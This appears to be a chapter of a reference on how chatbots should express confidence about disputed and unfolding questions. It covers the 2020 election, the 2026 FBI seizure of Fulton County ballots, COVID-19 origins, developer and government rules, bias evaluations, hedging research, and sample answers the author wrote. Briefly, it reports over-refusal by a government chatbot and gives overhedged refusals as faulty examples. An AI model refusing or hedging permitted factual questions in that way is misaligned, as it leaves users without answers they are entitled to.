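4. What finding would reopen the question, and has anyone looked for it? John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that we can trust our best-supported beliefs only because anybody is free to try to refute them.

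A model should be nearly certain of a claim that passes all four tests. A claim that fails any of them may still be true, but the model should be less confident of it. The tests do not include the number of people who believe a claim or the view of whichever government is in power.

### The FBI's seizure of Fulton County's ballots

The evidence from 2020 to 2022 (hand counts, court cases and reviews, several of them by Republicans) easily passes these tests. The federal government has since reopened the subject, so a model has to apply the tests again to what the government has found.

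On 28 January 2026, FBI agents searched the election hub of Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, and took more than 650 boxes of ballots and other records from 2020. An agent's affidavit for the search warrant listed five alleged defects in the count. NPR's *The FBI seizure of Georgia 2020 election ballots relies on debunked claims* (2026) compared the list with reports by Georgia's investigators, who had looked into the same complaints years earlier.

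| Alleged defect | What the state's investigators found |
|---|---|
| Missing ballot images | The complaint relied on wrong calculations and irrelevant records; the law did not then require counties to keep the images |
| Ballots scanned more than once | Partly confirmed: workers scanned some batches twice during the machine recount |
| Inconsistent tallies in the hand count | Normal human error; across the state, the margin moved by about 0.01% of the vote |
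| Fraudulent ballots added to the count | No support, after interviews with witnesses and a review of the batches |
| Changing totals during the recount | Wrong calculations and irrelevant records again |

The double scanning was a mistake, and the State Election Board reprimanded the county for it. But the hand count had confirmed Biden's lead before the recount began, and the investigators concluded that the errors they found did not affect the accuracy of the result. The FBI agent mentioned some of the state's investigations but left out that conclusion.

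Fulton County asked a federal court to return the records, but Judge J.P. Boulee refused in May. According to KSL's *Trump administration can keep 2020 election ballots seized from Georgia, judge rules*, he called the affidavit "certainly far from perfect" but found that the agent had not intentionally lied or shown "callous disregard" for the county's rights. The ruling decided who keeps the records and gave no support to the claim that Trump won Georgia.

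The criminal inquiry is also narrower than the public argument about it. The two possible crimes are failing to keep election records and depriving residents of a fair count. ABC11's *Trump director of election security sparked Georgia office raid, affidavit says* quotes the agent's argument in the affidavit that intentional defects would break federal law whether or not they decided the outcome. So a conviction would not by itself show that the wrong candidate won. A conviction may not be possible either, because the government's lawyers have named no individual targets and have not disputed that the time limit for prosecuting both crimes appears to have passed.

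Groves (2026), in *FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia’s 2020 election*, describes an internal FBI memo that assigned 260 analysts about 708 record checks each, some 184,000 in all, with a deadline of 17 July. The memo does not identify the records. In November, federal authorities interviewed Richard Barron, who ran Fulton County's elections in 2020. Groves (2026), in *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board*, reports that the inquiry was ten months old by then and prosecutors had charged nobody.

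That article is about a separate case in the state courts. On 24 November, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ordered the county to give the State Election Board, which has a Republican majority, unredacted copies of the records the FBI had taken. The county appealed, and the next day she put her order on hold until the appeal is decided (ABC News' *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records* (2026)). The case began with subpoenas the board served in 2024 and concerns who may see the records. A chatbot could misread "judge orders county to hand over 2020 ballots" as a sign that the court had found something, and it could miss that the order was in force for only a day.

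### The president's address of 16 July

In *Address to the Nation on Election Security*, Trump (2026) announced the release of classified documents and called their contents "brand-new and irrefutable information". He said that a Chinese operation had obtained 220 million American voter files, that intelligence officials had carried out a cover-up, that voting machines were open to attack, that there were false voter registrations in Michigan, and that about 278,000 noncitizens were on the voter rolls. He promised action so that the country could never "watch a stolen election again" and urged Congress to pass a bill requiring voters to show photo identification and proof of citizenship.

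Several groups of journalists and analysts checked the documents. AP's *Trump says these documents prove his false claims of election fraud* (2026) reports that they contain no evidence that China or any other foreign power manipulated the vote in 2020 or any other year. *FactChecking Trump's Election Security Speech* (Gore, Farley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Trump offered no evidence of widespread fraud. The most detailed review, *Everything Trump’s Election Speech Did Not Prove* (Bower, Curlee and colleagues, 2026), takes the allegations one at a time. It finds that each stops well short of showing that a vote was changed, and points out that a vulnerability in a system doesn't mean anyone broke into it.

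Campaigns routinely buy and sell voter files, and the documents confirm that China bought some from data brokers and copied others from the web. Chinese officials used them to study American public opinion. An intelligence memo from January 2020 judged that foreign adversaries could compromise election systems, but not that any had done so. The documents about rigged voting machines in Venezuela concerned Venezuela's own elections, and even there the CIA had not definitively confirmed large-scale electronic fraud.

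The wrongdoing in Michigan was real. A canvassing group working for Democrats submitted about 6,000 voter registration applications in Muskegon County, and several hundred had irregularities such as wrong addresses. The clerk alerted the authorities, who voided the flawed registrations before the election. Even if all 6,000 applications had produced illegal votes for Biden, those votes would have made up less than 4% of his margin in the state. The count of noncitizens came from unverified matches between databases known to contain errors, and the government did not allege that any of these people had voted.

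Trump cited one item that sounds much more serious, a 2020 FBI report that China had tried to manufacture illegal ballots for Biden. The report was raw intelligence, which records what a source said before anyone has checked it. Bower and colleagues point out that such a report can justify an investigation but can't establish that its contents are true. After the election, the intelligence agencies, then led by Trump's own appointee John Ratcliffe, found no indication that any foreign actor had tried to alter the casting or counting of votes. Some analysts dissented because they thought China had tried to hurt Trump's chances through propaganda, but they too acknowledged having no information that China had tried to interfere with the voting process.

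Officials blacked out so much of the released material that outsiders can't fully evaluate it. The redacted parts could in principle contain stronger evidence, but the White House chose what to publish and had every reason to choose its best material.

### How much an inquiry should change a model's confidence

By Bayes' rule, the Fulton inquiry is weak evidence of fraud if officials would have opened it whether or not fraud had occurred. It began with a referral from Kurt Olsen, a lawyer who had tried to help Trump overturn the 2020 result and now works on election security for the White House. It rests on complaints that the state had already examined. Given its priorities, the administration would probably have opened the inquiry even if there had been no fraud.

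Suppose the chance of this inquiry was 95% if large-scale fraud had occurred in Fulton County and 90% if it had not. The likelihood ratio would be 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which would raise a 0.1% probability of fraud to 0.106%. But if a prosecutor with no stake in the answer had a 60% chance of opening an inquiry after such fraud and a 2% chance otherwise, the ratio would be 30, and an inquiry would raise the same 0.1% to 2.9%.

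The results of an inquiry matter more than its existence. If large-scale fraud had occurred, there might be an even chance that ten months of work on the original ballots would have produced charges or published proof. Without such fraud, the work would almost certainly have produced neither. The absence of both so far therefore has a likelihood ratio of about one half, which lowers the probability from 0.106% to 0.053%. It shouldn't count for much more, since investigators usually keep their evidence secret while a case is open. A final report of no significant fraud would be stronger evidence, particularly from an administration that had hoped for the opposite.

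Strong evidence of fraud would look different from anything published so far. For example, investigators might find paper ballots in Georgia that match no recorded voter, in numbers close to Biden's margin of 11,779 votes there. They would have to document who had held the ballots since 2020, including after the FBI took them, let experts from both parties examine them, and explain why the checks on the number of voters had missed the extra ballots.

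Even that finding would change only the answer about Georgia. Without the state's 16 electors, Biden would still have had 290, or 20 more than he needed. A model should therefore distinguish three claims: that a county made errors or broke the law, that Trump won a particular state, and that Trump won the presidency. If a court convicted a Fulton County official, the model should report the conviction fully and still answer that Biden won the presidency.

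### A question that institutions closed too early

The origin of COVID-19 is a useful contrast. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in the medical journal *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the suspicions. The signatories declared no competing interests.

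On 8 February 2021, Facebook added the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made or manufactured to the list of falsehoods it would remove. The next day, the head of an international team that the World Health Organization (WHO) had sent to Wuhan called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The team had worked jointly with Chinese scientists and had not audited the laboratories, so this was weaker confirmation than it looked. In March, the WHO's director-general said that the team had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough. In May, eighteen scientists called for a proper investigation of both natural and laboratory origins in a letter to the journal *Science*. On 26 May, President Biden gave US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the question, and Facebook dropped its rule.

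The claim that Facebook removed was narrower than the laboratory hypothesis as a whole, which also includes the possibility that a researcher caught a natural, unengineered virus while collecting or studying samples. When the agencies reported in August 2021, most of them thought the virus had probably not been genetically engineered, but they disagreed about whether a laboratory accident had started the outbreak. The removed claim has therefore held up worse than the broader one, which people often confuse with it, though neither had been disproved when Facebook acted.

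Official assessments of COVID-19's origin still differed in 2025. In January, the CIA moved from having no view to favouring a research-related origin, with low confidence. The FBI and the Department of Energy also favoured a laboratory origin, while other US agencies leaned towards natural exposure. In June, the WHO's scientific advisory group concluded that the weight of available evidence pointed to spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. One member of the group had resigned, and three others asked to have their names removed from the report.

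Experts who disagree about the origin of COVID-19 have real evidence to argue over. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan, and some swabs from the market contained genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the same city, studied related bat viruses, but nobody has published evidence that it held this virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak.

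China had not given the advisory group the genetic sequences from many early patients, full details of the animals on sale, or records of the laboratories' work and safety. That suspicious-looking secrecy is weak evidence, for the same reason that the Fulton inquiry is. A government embarrassed by its wildlife trade might have withheld the same information.

| Test | "Biden won the 2020 election" | "The virus did not come from a laboratory" |
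|---|---|---|
| Does decisive evidence exist? | Yes: paper ballots, hand-counted in Georgia | No: neither an infected animal nor a laboratory record |
| Have opponents checked it? | Yes: Republican officials and reviewers, and now the FBI | Only partly: outsiders have not seen the key records |
| Has anyone examined the objections? | Yes: courts held hearings on the merits in 30 cases | Only partly: no independent audit of the laboratories |
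| What would reopen or settle it? | Proof of enough false votes in at least three states; nobody has found it in one | An infected animal from the time, or early laboratory records |

A model should answer the questions of who won the 2020 US presidential election and where COVID-19 came from very differently, although both divide the public and involve accusations of a cover-up. It should name Biden as the winner of the election. On COVID-19, it should say that nobody has established the origin, then describe the evidence for each possibility and what is missing. In the author's judgement, more than 90% confidence in either origin is hard to justify on the evidence published by mid-2025.

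New claims about COVID-19 need the same care as claims about the election, because governments can make overconfident claims about open questions as well as settled ones. Bower and colleagues note that Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, released documents on the origins of COVID-19 with claims that often went beyond what the documents said.

### The rules that developers and governments have published

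*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its models, rejects a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind of helpfulness. It says Claude's uncertainty should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also asks for balance on genuinely contested questions but warns against false balance, and says Claude should state plainly that the Earth is round, for example.

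The freedom to disagree with official bodies matters in both cases. A model that deferred to official statements would have been too sure in February 2021 that the virus had not come from a laboratory, and might now doubt that Biden won, because the White House does. But a model could also use the clause to contradict a health agency because of a few bad papers. The clause sets no standard for how much evidence a disagreement needs, so developers have to supply one.

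OpenAI's Model Spec asks for an objective point of view by default. The model should describe significant views fairly, give them attention in proportion to the evidence for them, and state facts unambiguously when the support is strong. For the 2020 election, nearly all of the answer should explain how we know Biden won, with a sentence on who disputes it. For the origin of COVID-19, natural spillover and a lab leak both deserve several sentences. In an example from an early version of the Spec, published in May 2024, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model states the scientific consensus and then stops trying to persuade them. The same approach is sensible with users who deny the election result, as long as the model doesn't pretend to agree.

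In July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on language models bought by federal agencies. Its truth-seeking principle requires the models to be truthful, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its ideological neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

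In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance requiring agencies to write both principles into their contracts and obtain basic documentation from the seller, such as its rules for acceptable use and a summary of how the model works. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. If an agency ends a contract because the seller failed to comply, the order lets it charge the seller for removing the model.

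Read literally, the order supports a plain answer on 2020 and an uncertain one on COVID-19. Enforcement is the difficulty, because neither the order nor the guidance provides a way to settle a factual dispute between a seller and an agency, and the president, who heads the executive branch, rejects the 2020 election result. A company that wants to keep a federal contract therefore has a reason to hedge on that question. There is no good evidence that any company has done so because of the order. Pressure from the order could explain the refusals by the government's own chatbot, America.gov, in September 2026, but so could several innocent causes.

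### What a test of even-handedness measures

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an attempt to measure political balance. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and an argument for Republican healthcare policy. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

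Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The top four scores are too close to rank, and newer models have since replaced most of the six. GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to the set-up, since Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 none. Using a Claude model as the judge seems to have mattered less. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same replies, it agreed with the Claude judge 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise.

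The evaluation also measured how often a reply acknowledged the other side, either by using words such as "however" or by describing opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic had first published the Sonnet figure as 28% and corrected it eleven days later. Opus refused 5% of requests and Sonnet refused 3%.

This method suits questions about values, such as how to pay for healthcare, but it would be a bad way to test answers about settled facts. If one user asked for evidence that Biden won in 2020 and another asked for evidence that Trump did, an accurate model would give the first user much stronger evidence and lose marks for it. A model that made up an equally good case for Trump would get a perfect score. Anthropic avoids this mistake in its stated aims, which are for a model to be accurate on every topic and to offer several perspectives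 only where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But the score doesn't measure accuracy, so a high score can't show that a model handles disputed facts well.

A better test for facts would compare a model's calibration on settled claims that different sides find unwelcome. Many Republicans find Biden's 2020 win unwelcome, and some of Trump's opponents feel the same about his 2024 win. A model that states one of these results plainly and hedges the other is biased, even if its essays on healthcare are balanced.

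### Who decides that a question is closed?

Some critics fear that a few AI companies will decide which questions are closed, and that everyone who relies on their chatbots will be misled when those companies are wrong. Their best example is Facebook's rule on COVID-19. Facebook had consulted health authorities and was acting in an emergency, but it was still wrong to treat the matter as decided. The Election Truth Alliance similarly worries that models trained to regard American election results as sound will dismiss any sign of fraud.

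Others reply that presenting two sides of a settled fact misinforms people, and there is good evidence for this from journalism. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, examined leading American newspapers' coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although most climate scientists saw a substantial human contribution. In experiments, the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many experts took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side saw less agreement among the experts than those given only the numbers.

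Each camp is right about one of the two cases. Giving both sides was right for the origin of COVID-19, and removing one of them was a mistake. Giving both sides equal weight on who won the 2020 election would mislead people about a result that Trump's own allies have checked and failed to overturn.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all disputed claims pass the four tests, and that 99% of those are true, while 60% of the claims that fail are true. The table compares three ways of answering by their average penalty under the Brier score.

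| Policy | Claims that pass | Claims that fail | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| State everything with 99% confidence | 0.010 | 0.392 | 0.201 |
| Present everything as 50–50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| State 99% or 60%, depending on the tests | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.125 |

Developers will sometimes apply the tests wrongly. With these numbers, treating an open claim as settled adds 0.152 to its penalty, as does treating a settled claim as open. Using the tests therefore beats both blanket policies if the developer sorts more than half of the claims correctly. Critics could fairly answer that an average doesn't show the worst outcome, in which every major chatbot makes the same mistake about a question of worldwide interest.

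That risk is a reason to make the decisions easy to challenge. Facebook removed posts, so its users couldn't read the argument and judge it. A chatbot that names Biden as the winner, links to the counts and mentions who disagrees lets its users look further. It should still discuss the objections with anyone who raises them, and help a user who wants to make the strongest case for the other side.

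Developers could go further and publish a dated list of the disputed claims that they train their models to state plainly, with the evidence for each and the finding that would change the answer. The entry for the 2020 election would cite the paper ballots and court records, and say that the question would reopen if someone proved there were enough false votes to change the result in at least three states. Facebook could not have completed a similar entry for COVID-19 in February 2021, because it had no decisive evidence to cite.

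## What does a well-calibrated answer to a developing question look like?

A well-calibrated answer to a developing question starts with the best current answer, gives the date of the evidence, and specifies which claim each doubt applies to. It also has to use words that readers will understand as intended.

### What readers take from a chatbot's wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own confidence, taken from token probabilities, was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. For the readers' estimates,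 the figure was only 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording. Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them spot wrong answers. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers judged the answers more accurately. This analysis was a simulation using older models, so it shows only what matched wording could achieve.

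Hedges also change what people do. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of them. In two of the groups, half of its answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems…").

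| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges clearly improved people's overall accuracy, while the effect of impersonal hedges was too small to distinguish from chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

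The benefit of hedging depended on how often the search engine was wrong. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a right answer was as likely to be hedged as a wrong one. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 4 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, random hedging stops helping once a system is right about 70% of the time. For hedging to help with a more accurate chatbot, the chatbot has to hedge the answers that are doubtful.

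### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers may fear that hedges will make people distrust everything a chatbot tells them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In four online experiments, 4,249 people read news-style texts. Some saw only a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

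The vague sentence reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range reduced it by only 0.15. The sentence also reduced trust in the people who produced the figure by 0.21, and the range hardly reduced it at all. Some loss of trust in an uncertain figure is reasonable. In a field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range made the unemployment rate seem less certain without reducing trust in it.

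One experiment used figures on immigration, a subject that divides British opinion. People's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. That is encouraging for answers about disputed elections, although the study didn't test any. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly, if at all, and didn't change trust in its source.

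Small hedges may not register at all. Adding "estimated" before a number did not make readers of the online texts think the number was less certain. In *But it sounded confident*, people rated medical chatbots as confident whether their wording was firm or tentative. One of the tentative answers was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which sounds reassuring despite the "probably". The hedges that worked in Steyvers's and Kim's studies were blunt and came at the start, so a model that is really unsure should open with a full clause stating its uncertainty.

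There is still little evidence. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three papers on how AI systems convey certainty, with an average of 151 participants. None of the experiments above tested answers about an event in progress.

### How likely is "likely"?

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". The CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* uses the sentence to show how hard it is to convey an exact judgement in words. In a CIA survey, 240 analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers also consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts did, so readers of intelligence reports took them to be less certain than the writers intended.

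Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" to mean about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human readings of 115 phrases and found that people read "likely" as 66%, "very likely" as 85% and "almost certain" as 92%.

Duan and colleagues then had GPT-4o answer science questions using such phrases, and calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. The value was 36% for "very likely" and 68% for "almost certain". The exact values are doubtful because "likely" got zero, and "can" and "reasonable to assume" got the same value as "very likely", which suggests that the method had too few examples of some phrases.

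The two studies can both be right, even though one found that chatbots assign higher probabilities to words like "likely" than people do, and the other found that chatbots' answers are correct less often than people expect from such words. A model may treat "likely" as 80% and still be right much less often when it uses the word. Readers can't easily learn how one chatbot uses these expressions either, because *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that five commercial models' use of them depended heavily on the conversation and the subject.

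### A fixed scale

One remedy is to give each probability word a fixed numerical range. US intelligence agencies adopted such rules after some serious failures. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required checks on whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. The current directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), sets out seven such ranges. The examples in the table use the author's estimates for the 2020 election.

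| Term | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | On 7 November, Trump will become the lawful president-elect |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | At 2:50 a.m. on 4 November, Trump has carried Arizona |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | On election night, Trump will win |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | A fair coin will land heads |
| Likely | 55–80% | On election night, Biden will win |
| Very likely | 80–95% | At 2:50 a.m. on 4 November, Biden has carried Arizona |
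| Almost certain | 95–99% | On 7 November, Biden will become the lawful president-elect |

The scale stops at 99%, so none of its terms fits a settled claim. A model can state such a claim without a probability word. Calling Biden's 2020 victory "almost certain" today would imply at least ten times as much doubt as the evidence supports.

A fixed scale works only if readers know it. People in the study by Duan and colleagues read "almost certain" as 92%, which is below the directive's range. A chatbot that uses the scale should therefore put the numbers beside the word, as in "likely (55 to 80%)".

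The directive also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a "confidence level" in the same sentence. It uses "confidence level" for the quality of the evidence and "likelihood" for how probable the event is. An analyst can have excellent evidence that a coin is fair and still give heads only a 50% chance. On election night, the evidence was poor and Biden's chance of winning was moderate. A sentence such as "we have low confidence that Biden will probably win" mixes these two judgments.

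### What a percentage gains and risks

A percentage means the same thing to the writer and the reader, and an evaluator can score it later. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried adding percentages to two of its main product lines, according to a CIA history. But a chatbot's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, and that overconfidence grew as questions got harder. Questions about recent events are often hard, so the gap may be wider for them.

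A single figure can also look more exact than it is. Nobody could have defended "67%" over "63%" on election night, so a range is better. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) describe exact values, ranges and phrases as alternative ways to express uncertainty in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. For an election, raw counts are often more useful than any of these, because anyone can check that a candidate leads by 675,000 votes with 1.5 million left to count.

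### The parts of a good answer

A full answer to a developing question has five parts.

1. It opens with the best current answer. The intelligence directive asks for the main message up front, and warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.
2. It gives the date of the evidence, and the time if the facts are changing by the hour. Trump's lead in Pennsylvania shrank by more than half a million votes in about a day.
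3. It states what is confirmed and by whom. "The AP has called the race" and "the state has certified its count" are different kinds of confirmation.
4. It explains what is unknown and why.
5. It tells the user what will settle the question and when.

Naming who confirmed a fact is more useful than just adding links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they barely supported the answer.

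The reason for the uncertainty affects what the user should do next. The user has to wait if officials are still counting, but can look up the answer now if the model's training data is old. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. So "nobody knows yet" suits an unfinished count, while "my information ends in September 2024" suits a model with old training data.

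A well-calibrated answer hedges each claim separately. On 8 November 2020 the vote count supported more than 99% confidence that Biden had won enough states, while certification and the fraud allegations were less settled. An answer such as "Biden has probably won, but there are questions" applies the doubt about certification and fraud to the count as well. A reader who takes "probably" to mean about two in three will think there is a one-in-three chance that he lost the count.

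*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on where to mark uncertainty in an answer, found that marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. Marking the links between statements made people less likely to click on sources or search the web. A sentence explaining what is missing may work differently from these added markings, but developers should test that before relying on it.

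### "Who won the 2020 election?" on four dates

The author wrote all the sample answers in the rest of this section for this reference, including the faulty ones. The first four assume a model that can search, and use only evidence available on the date. This one is for the morning of 4 November 2020:

> Nobody knows yet. As of Wednesday morning, neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump has reached 270 electoral votes, and the Associated Press has not declared a winner. Biden has perhaps a 55 to 75% chance of winning. Trump leads by about 675,000 votes in Pennsylvania, but officials there still have more than 1.5 million ballots to count. Most are mail ballots, which probably favour Biden. Trump has claimed victory, but the count doesn't support that yet. Counting will probably take several more days.

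"Joe Biden won" would have been overconfident. It turned out to be correct, but the evidence that morning was not enough to support it. "The election is too uncertain to discuss. Please consult official sources" hedges too much, because the model could have given the state of the count, the ballots remaining and the reason for the delay with high confidence.

By 8 November the best answer had changed:

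> Joe Biden won. The Associated Press and the major television networks called the race yesterday, after his lead in Pennsylvania grew too large for Trump to overcome with the remaining ballots. The result is unofficial until the states certify their counts over the next few weeks. The electors vote on 14 December. Trump has not conceded and alleges fraud. Nobody has published evidence of fraud large enough to change the result, but investigators have had little time to look.

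"Biden's win is official, and there was no fraud" is overconfident on both points, because no disputed state had certified its count and investigators had barely started. "Biden may have won, but we won't know until the states certify" is too hedged, because there was real doubt about the legal process but very little left about the count.

On 15 December, the day after the electors voted, a model could have answered:

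> Joe Biden won. The electors voted yesterday and gave him 306 votes to Donald Trump's 232, after all the disputed states had certified their counts. Congress will count those votes on 6 January and will almost certainly accept them, because both houses would have to agree to reject any of them. Trump still claims that fraud cost him the election. Attorney General William Barr said on 1 December that the Justice Department had so far not found enough fraud to change the result.

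The overconfident version is "Biden's election is legally final, and the Justice Department has ruled out fraud." This goes too far because Congress still had to count the electoral votes, and Barr had described only what investigators had found so far. The overhedged version is "The networks project that Biden will win, pending certification." That would have been only slightly too cautious on 8 November, but it was out of date five weeks later.

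In December 2026 the answer is simple, though a user may want to know about the dispute:

> Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232. Donald Trump, who is president again, still says the election was stolen. Hand counts, court cases and reviews, several of them by Republicans, found no fraud large enough to change the result. The FBI seized 2020 ballots from Fulton County, Georgia, in January 2026. Prosecutors had charged nobody by late November, and Biden would still have won without Georgia.

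"Biden won, and there was no fraud anywhere" is overconfident. Officials identified a few hundred potential cases of fraud, and a user who knows of one will have a reason to distrust the rest of the answer. "According to official results Biden won, but the outcome remains disputed and the FBI is investigating" is overhedged, even though every part of it is true. "According to official results" suggests that other results might be better, and the ending makes a dispute among people sound like doubt about the count. The answer also omits the evidence a reader would need to weigh the investigation.

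### An event after the cutoff

A model that cannot search needs a different answer. Suppose its training data ends in September 2024, and a user asks in January 2026 whether US forces have captured Nicolás Maduro:

> I have no record of this, but it may have happened after my training data ends in September 2024. Maduro was president of Venezuela then. I can't search the web here, but you could check a news agency such as the AP or Reuters.

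The sample answer tells the user how old the model's information is and where to find something newer. Saying "This did not happen" would be overconfident, and it would repeat the mistake ChatGPT made when *Wired* asked about the raid. "I can't discuss political events" hedges too much, because it hides the real reason the model can't answer fully and leaves out what it does know.

Denying recent events can badly hurt a model's Brier score, for which lower is better. Suppose users ask about 100 surprising events that may have happened since the model's cutoff, and 60 of them did. A model that gives each event a 1% chance scores 0.6 × 0.99² + 0.4 × 0.01², or about 0.59, while one that gives each a 50% chance scores 0.25. The 1% answer would score better only if fewer than about a quarter of the events had happened. The true share is probably higher than that, because people often ask about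 an event after they have just seen it reported.

The sample wording is wrong for events before the cutoff. If a user asks whether US forces captured Maduro in 2019, the model should answer no, because its training data would contain many reports of it if they had.

### When one sentence is enough

Someone who types "who won?" may not want five sentences, and some evidence favors short answers. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at judging the answers, so a long list of caveats could make a weak answer look stronger. Each sample answer can be shortened to one sentence.

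| When the user asks | One-sentence answer |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2020 | Nobody knows yet, though Biden is the slight favourite, because Pennsylvania alone still has more than 1.5 million ballots to count. |
| 8 November 2020 | Joe Biden won, according to the AP and the major networks, although the states have not yet certified the result. |
| 15 December 2020 | Joe Biden won, and Congress will count the electors' votes on 6 January. |
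| December 2026 | Joe Biden won. |
| January 2026, no search, data ending in September 2024 | I have no record of Maduro's capture, but it may have happened since September 2024, so please check today's news. |

Every 2020 election answer from 8 November onwards begins by naming the winner, and the one for 4 November still gives a favourite, so these answers are not especially cautious. The short versions include only the doubt most likely to change what the user does next, and a chatbot can supply the rest if asked. By December 2026 no such doubt about the winner remains, so three words are enough. A journalist about to publish on 4 November would need the longer version, because "slight favourite" leaves out which ballots remain uncounted and why Trump's lead in Pennsylvania could disappear.
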